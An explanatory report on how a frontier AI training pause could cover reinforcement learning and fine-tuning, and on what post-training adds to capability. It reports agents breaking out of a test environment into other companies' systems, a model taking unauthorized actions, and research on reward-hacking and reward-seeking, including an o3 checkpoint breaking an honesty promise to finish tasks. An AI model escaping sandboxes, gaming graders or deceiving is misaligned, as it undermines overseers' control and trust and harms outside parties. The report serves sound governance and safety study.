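# Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning under a frontier AI training pause

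## What pretraining, post-training and a training pause are

A training pause is a commitment, or a legal duty, to stop training the most capable AI models for a period of time. These are mostly large language models, neural networks that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts a network's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behavior depends, and developers do it in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it teaches the text predictor to act as an assistant, write programs or solve mathematical problems.

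Whoever writes a pause must decide how much of this counts as training. The answer mattered less when most gains came from bigger pretraining runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

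### How developers make a model

According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a question, it may well produce more questions of the same kind.

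Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. The developer collects requests with good responses and trains the base model on them, using the same predict-and-correct procedure on a far smaller, chosen set of examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a single stage of training on examples that include mathematics, coding, science, tool use, role-playing and safety. Because the same run teaches both safety and programming, the developers could not stop one and continue the other without redesigning the run.

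For many requests, judging an answer is easier than writing a perfect one, and reinforcement learning (RL) uses such judgements. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that RL from human feedback starts with people ranking alternative answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings which answers people tend to prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, within limits that preserve its language ability. Direct preference optimization does much the same job without a reward model, by adjusting the weights directly from the comparisons, so a rule that named only RL might not cover it.

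The judge doesn't have to be a person. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an RL system that can take its scores from a reward model, another language model acting as judge, known correct answers, or running the code the model wrote.

Known answers and working code matter most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. A computer can check whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, and can do so millions of times if needed. Bengio and colleagues call training on such checks RL with verifiable rewards. For longer jobs, such as repairing software, the model also needs tools and a starting state. Developers call the tools, starting state and grader together an environment.

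Developers can alternate between fine-tuning and RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RL for reasoning famous: a small round of supervised fine-tuning, a large round of RL, a second round of fine-tuning on the RL model's best outputs, then more RL. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who keep correcting and updating their models after release through continual fine-tuning, so that capabilities accumulate over successive rounds without a new pretraining run.

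Pretraining and post-training can also run on the same hardware, so the hardware does not distinguish them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes running pretraining, fine-tuning and a short RL stage on one cluster of 2,048 chips. Pretraining took most of the cluster's time, which left room for only light post-training, and the developers planned more for the next version. If a pause stopped pretraining on such a cluster, that time would be available for post-training.

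### One step of reinforcement learning

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes the RL loop in unusual detail. One step goes as follows.

1. The system draws a task from a prepared set. For mathematics, Mistral started from about 700,000 problems and kept 38,000, after removing those whose answers a program could not check and those that were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.
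2. Machines called generators, which run the current version of the model, write several complete attempts at the task. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. Verifiers score the rollouts. One program compares a mathematical answer with the reference answer; another runs submitted code against 20 tests. A rollout in the wrong format scores 0, the right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9.
4. Trainers, the machines that hold the main copy of the weights, update them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely.
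5. The trainers send the new weights to the generators, in under five seconds even for a large model, and the next rollouts come from a slightly different model.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the generators write eight rollouts, all in the right format, and two reach the correct answer. Ignoring Mistral's minor adjustments for length and language, the two correct rollouts score 1.0 and the other six score 0.1, for an average of 0.325. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.675 and each wrong one −0.225, and the update pushes the model toward or away from each rollout in proportion to its advantage. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero. Mistral discards such groups, and they are also why it chose the difficulty of its problems so carefully.

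In a real run, the steps overlap. The longest rollouts can take five times as long as the shortest, so Mistral runs its generators continuously to keep machines from sitting idle. A long rollout may begin under one version of the weights and finish several versions later. Generation also takes up much of the hardware. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a small group of machines for weight updates, a larger group for rollouts, and a separate cluster for scoring. To an outside observer, most of an RL run looks like a model writing text, which is also what a model does when it serves customers.

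### Measuring training in FLOP

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, shows where the standard estimate comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter (for this purpose, another word for a weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6. So, for a model with N parameters and a text of T tokens:

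- training takes about 6 × N × T FLOP;
- generating takes about 2 × N × T FLOP.

For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters. The rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. The omitted compute was typically under 10% of the total for the models in OpenAI's paper. The fuller formula in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) includes an attention term that grows with the length of the text, so the figure of 2 is somewhat low for a reasoning model's very long rollouts.

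Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth as much. Generating a single 10,000-token RL rollout takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, plus another 6 × 10^15 if the model is trained on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates an RL run's compute by adding generation and training in this way, plus one more forward pass over the same rollouts by a reference copy of the model.

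### What a pause is, and who might adopt one

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later, from pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes. He divides pacing into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and caps on how much progress may happen at a time. He complains that nobody has worked out what any of this means in practice. The distinction matters politically. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues for slowing down in the same essay. The distinction matters less for drafting rules, because a pacing rule that stops any training, even for a few weeks, needs a definition of training just as a pause does.

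A company can decide on its own to pause training, and in 2026 several did, though the pauses differed in scope. In July, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been forced to pause its model training because its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest frontier RL run while it studied signs of misalignment (Heath, *Will Anthropic slow down?*, 2026). Anthropic stopped work in some of its training environments to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models practise (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Later in the year, it delayed only the pretraining of its next model, from November to January.

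Several companies could also agree to stop together, which would ease the worry that a company stopping alone would fall behind. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

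A state could impose a pause by law. The legislation Amodei has in mind would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, with 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies (Willison, 2026), asked the US government to support work on the necessary tools. States could also bind one another by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a separate cap for post-training.

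The definition matters more when trust is lower. A company that pauses its own work knows what it meant and can quickly change its mind about a borderline run. Rivals and governments have only the text, and each will suspect the others of interpreting it in their own favor.

### Narrow and wide definitions

A pause on pretraining alone is attractive because frontier pretraining runs are large and long, and stopping them leaves existing products untouched. But companies could keep improving the models they already have. Mistral made Magistral Medium by applying RL alone to an existing model, Mistral Medium 3, and reported a "nearly 50% boost" on problems from a well-known American mathematics contest. A ban on new pretraining would not have prevented this. When Anthropic announced its delay, a commenter under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six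 Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had perhaps just finished a round of pretraining and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, as it would have done anyway. The commenter gave no evidence that this happened, but a pretraining-only pause would permit it.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, on different data. If a rule covered only pretraining, a developer would have a strong incentive to label just the early part of a training run "pretraining" and call the rest something else.

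A pause could instead cover every process that changes a model's weights by learning, which is close to how Scher and colleagues define a training run. Developers could not avoid this pause by relabelling their training, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work. A hospital could not adapt a general model to its radiological images, and developers could not train away faults that users found after release. Safety training would stop as well, since the RL stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code also teaches them to be helpful, honest and harmless, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If a model turned out to be helping intruders break into computers, its owner could filter its inputs and outputs or withdraw it, but could not retrain it. That might be tolerable for six weeks, but Scher and colleagues have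 a halt of possibly decades in mind, and a ban on all retraining for that long would leave people using models with known, uncorrected defects.

Neither extreme looks usable for a pause of any length, so the line has to run somewhere through post-training. The difficulty is to place it so that product and safety work can continue, capabilities do not keep climbing, and an outsider can check which of the two is happening. A drafter has to settle these points, roughly in this order:

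1. Does the pause cover pretraining only, or post-training as well?
2. Which operations count towards a compute limit, and do they add to what the developer spent on the model before the pause?
3. How large may a permitted fine-tuning run be?
4. How can an inspector tell an RL run from ordinary service to customers?
5. What tests show that a fine-tuned model is no more capable than the stored version from before the pause?
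6. May developers train other models on a paused model's outputs?
7. Which updates may models already in use receive?
8. Does safety training get an exemption, and who decides what qualifies?
9. May developers go on building environments and reward models for the day the pause ends?

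## How large reinforcement-learning runs have become and what they change

When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, a pause could have left out RL without losing much. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new kind of training rather than to much more compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) estimates that the total cost of training the first reasoning models was about 1.01 times that of their base models. RL compute has since grown much faster than total training compute, but developers disclose little about it, so most figures are outsiders' estimates.

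### From one percent to parity

OpenAI has disclosed the ratio between the training compute of o1 and its successor, o3, but no absolute figures. A chart from o3's launch plots scores on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, against training compute, and shows the final o3 with ten times as much as o1. The presenters did not explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it was RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total would have solved almost nothing. By Epoch's count, o3 came out four months after o1.

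Other developers have released enough detail for rough estimates of absolute size.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10^19 FLOP | under 0.01% | Microsoft disclosed the number of rollouts; Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens for each |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | under 1% | Nvidia disclosed 140,000 chip-hours; Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation |
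| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o3 (OpenAI) | ten times o1's | unknown | OpenAI's chart; Epoch AI inferred the meaning of the axis |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | unknown | about 100% | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

The two smallest runs, Nvidia's and Microsoft's, are poor guides to the frontier. Before RL, both companies fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia, o3-mini for Microsoft), which left less for RL to improve. R1 is a better guide to o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. R1's RL phase cost only about $1 million, which Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares with the tens of millions that leading companies often spend on pretraining one model.

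In 2025 Epoch forecast that if RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs in perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute overall, about fourfold a year, because a developer cannot use more compute for RL than it has in total. xAI seems to have reached that point almost immediately, since the Grok 4 chart of July 2025 shows about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but not quite there.

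In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest frontier RL run. By then, such a run was large enough for a company to pause separately from its other training. Not all smaller developers have scaled up RL in the same way. Arcee's RL stage, for example, was short.

Figures for single runs also leave out most of the computing behind them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings in which two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing. Final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, took an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The spending totals come from the filings, but the cost of the final runs is Denain and Wu's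 estimate, with wide error bars. A pause that limited only final RL runs would therefore leave developers free to keep finding out which tasks and reward models work best.

### How much capability the extra compute buys

A large run matters to a pause only if it makes the model much better. Ord argues that RL takes a lot of compute to do that. His main evidence is a pair of charts from the launch of o1, which show AIME scores rising with RL compute and with inference compute, the computing a model uses while answering. Each chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Across that range, more inference lifts the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL lifts it from about 33% to 66%. Ord takes the RL slope to be half the inference slope, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A developer would have to multiply RL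 compute by 10,000 to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by 100.

The exact number depends on how one reads the charts. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain needs about 4,000 times more RL, not 10,000. But in Ord's second chart, from the o3 launch, a 10,000-fold increase in RL raises the score from about 26% to 88%. He also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, which fits his rule that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker support because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 received ten times as much RL as o3.

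He attributes much of the benefit of RL to teaching a model to use a longer chain of reasoning. When he compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it, the gain at an equal number of tokens is small. Most of the improvement appears when the newer model writes about 30 times as much. A training pause would not affect that part of the gain, since customers can pay for longer answers from a model whose weights never change.

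In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model perhaps 3 bits of information. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model writes a whole rollout and receives at most 1 bit. That is 0.0001 bits per token for rollouts of 10,000 tokens, and a hundred times less for rollouts of a million. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are worth far more than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment. Ord guesses that RL teaches narrow skills very well but improves performance less on subjects the developer did not train on. If so, an inspector who tests only general knowledge could miss most of what a run has changed.

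Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but warns against relying on the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the original axes, there are few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. RL methods have probably improved too. In one study of RL scaling, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch also expects that better and more varied tasks have raised the returns to RL since o1 and o3.

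The two positions give quite different results for a pause on pretraining alone. By Ord's rule, multiplying RL compute by some factor is worth multiplying inference by the square root of that factor. If a developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining moves one pretraining budget into RL, it doubles its RL compute, which is worth about 1.4 times as much inference. A developer whose RL is still 1% of pretraining would get a hundredfold increase from the same move, worth ten times as much inference. So the pause would be least effective at companies that had done the least RL beforehand. If the slope has doubled since o1, as Epoch's example suggests it might have, those gains become 2 times and 100 times.

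A pause would change more than compute. A developer with no pretraining to do could move its researchers to RL methods, and Ord's curves don't account for that.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL can teach a model anything it could not already do. Some think RL only elicits existing abilities, making the model find the right solution more often when the base model could already find it occasionally. Others think RL can build abilities that the base model lacked. A ban on pretraining would put a ceiling on progress if the first view is right, but not if the second is.

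The usual test is called pass-at-k. The model makes k separate attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is zero for any k if p is zero. A base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving the problem with 100 attempts and a 99% chance with 500.

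Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 30% and the base model 1%. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a similar reversal in real models, where the RL versions did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. Later work, such as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), cites this result as evidence that RL narrows the range of what a model writes.

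The best-known reply is ProRL, also from 2025, which ran RL for longer and on less familiar tasks. On many of these tasks, the small base model failed on every attempt, while the trained version succeeded every time. This doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of success, since after 1,000 straight failures the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. But a solution that rare is of little use to anyone who cannot check thousands of attempts, so for practical purposes the trained model had a new ability. Epoch also argues that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, citing many of the long tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests how much work AI agents can do alone.

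A result from November 2026 may explain part of the disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes tests in which a usual tool sometimes fails and the model has to switch to another, such as from a key to a hammer to open a chest. On problems kept out of training, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy, and it helped even with rules that appeared rarely in pretraining. When switching was rarely needed, however, RL made things worse. The key usually worked, so training kept rewarding it, and the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. The outcome seems to depend on whether the run contains enough successful examples of the general skill of switching after a failure, not on whether it contains this particular chest.

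This makes the developer's choice of tasks, and of training before RL, very important. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* reports better generalisation after RL when the earlier supervised fine-tuning includes more varied solutions. The proposed explanation is that variety leaves more problems on which some rollouts succeed and others fail, and RL learns only from problems with such mixed results. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and 64 mathematics problems. Still, a developer could use a small fine-tuning run to get the model to produce a rare solution occasionally, then use RL to make it common. This would raise the limit set by the base model, even if RL alone never creates anything new.

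If RL mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, inspectors could estimate the ceiling on what it can achieve before a pause by giving the base model a very large number of attempts at each problem. Later RL should not take the model far past that ceiling. If RL creates new abilities, the estimate becomes outdated as training continues, and the rule has to limit RL directly or require repeated testing of the resulting models.

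Even if RL only elicits skills a model already has, I doubt that pausing only pretraining would be safe. An agent that must complete 50 steps in a row, and gets each one right 90% of the time, finishes about 0.5% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 60%. RL could therefore make a useless agent useful or dangerous just by making its existing skills reliable.

### Changes in what a model aims for

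RL can also change what a model aims for. The grader, which scores a model's rollouts, never matches the developer's wishes perfectly, and the model may come to work for the score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Reward-hacking is behavior that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, but write honest code because it concludes that the grader would catch it. Its behavior would look fine as long as it believed its work was being checked.

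Ordinary tests therefore have trouble detecting reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the two copies write code differently, each following its own supposed grader, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time.

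They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in an OpenAI run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the invented documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. The drop to 9% shows how much of it depended on what the model believed the grader rewards.

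This evidence comes from one lineage of models, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested for the same effect by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and did not find it. That was a course project on one model, and it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that RL on checkable answers always produces reward-seeking.

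A model can pick up such a habit without anyone rewarding it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of eight rollouts, the model wrote a line about what the grader would check in both correct rollouts and in one of the six wrong ones. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.675 and each wrong one −0.225, so the advantages of the three rollouts with that line add up to 0.675 + 0.675 − 0.225 = +1.125, and those of the other five to −1.125. The update makes the habit more common simply because it appeared alongside success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where a trait plays no part in the reward. The trait spreads when it tends to occur with better actions and declines when it tends to occur with worse ones.

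Variety in training may favor reward-seeking. A trick for one kind of task raises reward only on that task, but reasoning about what the grader rewards can help on all of them, so each new environment can reinforce the habit. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it can become dominant given enough different environments, provided that it brings some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model makes unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the reward-seeking approach to it.

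Testing such arguments requires measurements from real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, present a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and they check it on real RL runs.

A FLOP limit would treat a run that practises a single product task the same as one that spreads equal compute over thousands of varied environments. If more varied training does favor reward-seeking in frontier models, the second run is more likely to change what the model aims for, and a test of capability alone would not reveal that change. The test by Højmark and colleagues might, but it involves fine-tuning each copy of the model on about 20 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that takes roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per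 copy, a tiny amount that a ban on all fine-tuning would still forbid.

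## Testing a pause that covers only pretraining

The narrowest pause, on pretraining alone, would be a good rule if most new abilities came from better base models. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough figures to test whether they did. OpenAI had also proposed limits on pretraining, and Anthropic had delayed its own next pretraining run.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

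*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), makes the case for concentrating on pretraining. It argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large corpus. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task, because a program that predicts the next word well needs fewer bits to record the actual one. On this view, a developer's progress in compression is the best guide to what its models will be able to do.

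Pretraining loss measures that progress. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the base model gives to each token that actually comes next in text outside its training data. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has privately tracked this loss since at least 2019 and, starting with GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open problems in mathematics when it fell to about 0.76.

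*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow.

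A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute. It applies to a good base model however little compute was used to train it. Developers keep finding ways to get a better base model from the same number of FLOP, which a compute limit doesn't account for. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

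Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, go through for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure has no direct connection to evaluations that a developer could act on.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

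The first problem is mostly technical. Suppose two models give a 1,000-word passage the same probability, whose negative logarithm is 1,200. One company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600. The first company reports a loss of 0.92 per token and the second 0.75, though the two models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and defenders of the proposal replied that this adjustment is easy. The companies also test on different text, each on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

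They treat the second and fourth weaknesses as difficulties in deciding when to slow down, which worry them little because they think the time has already come. The third weakness is more serious for a pause on pretraining alone. Pachocki does propose limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which could include a measurement that covers RL. But Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, asked whether OpenAI meant to allow all post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting only pretraining would be insufficient, and would start by stopping all training until the companies had agreed on rules.

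### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company needed time to bring its alignment and security, especially the protection of its model weights, up to the standard it wanted for the next generation. He says that no incident prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

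The delay applies to the pretraining of one model. It does not limit RL or fine-tuning on Anthropic's existing models, some of which are newer than anything it sells. Charts that Anthropic published on December 4 include three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. As 机器之心 describes the charts, the November model has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anthropic therefore had a better base model the same month the delay began. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, which suggests it expects to build more of them.

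The delay is still genuine. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would slow post-training as well. A rule that copied only the delay would not require that reassignment. OpenAI's September pause was wider. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that it covered both training and evaluation of the company's top models.

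The effects of a pretraining delay also take time to appear. A run due to start in November would have taken weeks or months to produce a finished model, so customers and rivals notice little during the delay. The next generation of models arrives six weeks late unless the company makes up the time.

### Models that improved on nearly the same base

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, even as companies were turning to reasoning models. If that assumption were right, two models with the same pretraining loss should be about equally capable. OpenAI's models provide an approximate test. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and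 more RL compute.

Kaplan, replying to Pachocki, gave numbers for this period. His capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the whole table of results, a method borrowed from educational testing. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference note on the organisation behind the index, Anthropic added many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 on the public version in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026, by Epoch AI's figures.

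| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | close to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | close to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | close to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was pretrained on a larger scale but lacked o3's training in reasoning. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, 14 times the drop for o3, but its score was only 10 points higher.

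Suppose developers had agreed in 2024 not to train any base model with a loss below 0.89. Training GPT-4.5 would have violated the agreement, while OpenAI could have released o3 without coming near the limit, although o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. A stricter limit of 0.903 would have prohibited o3, but it would also have prohibited GPT-4.5 and still allowed o1, which scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5. No loss limit could stop o3 and permit GPT-4.5, because o3 gained its advantage after the stage of training at which loss is measured.

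The three Claude models show the same pattern, with smaller differences. Part of the seven-point rise from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 comes from longer answers, if Ord's comparison is right, but the model learned to make good use of the extra length in post-training.

OpenAI's own chart suggests that the pattern lasted longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. If so, a loss limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released over those years.

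This reading depends on a chart with known problems. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small, and its tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is more reliable because all three share a base model.

The more recent part of the chart supports Pachocki's view. Mowshowitz finds that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, that the gains were very large by GPT-6.2, and that OpenAI's newest internal model has improved further. Models also became able to resolve open mathematical problems over the same period. So although the o3 comparison shows that a company can make a lot of progress without a better base model, a pretraining pause would have blocked more progress in 2026 than in 2024.

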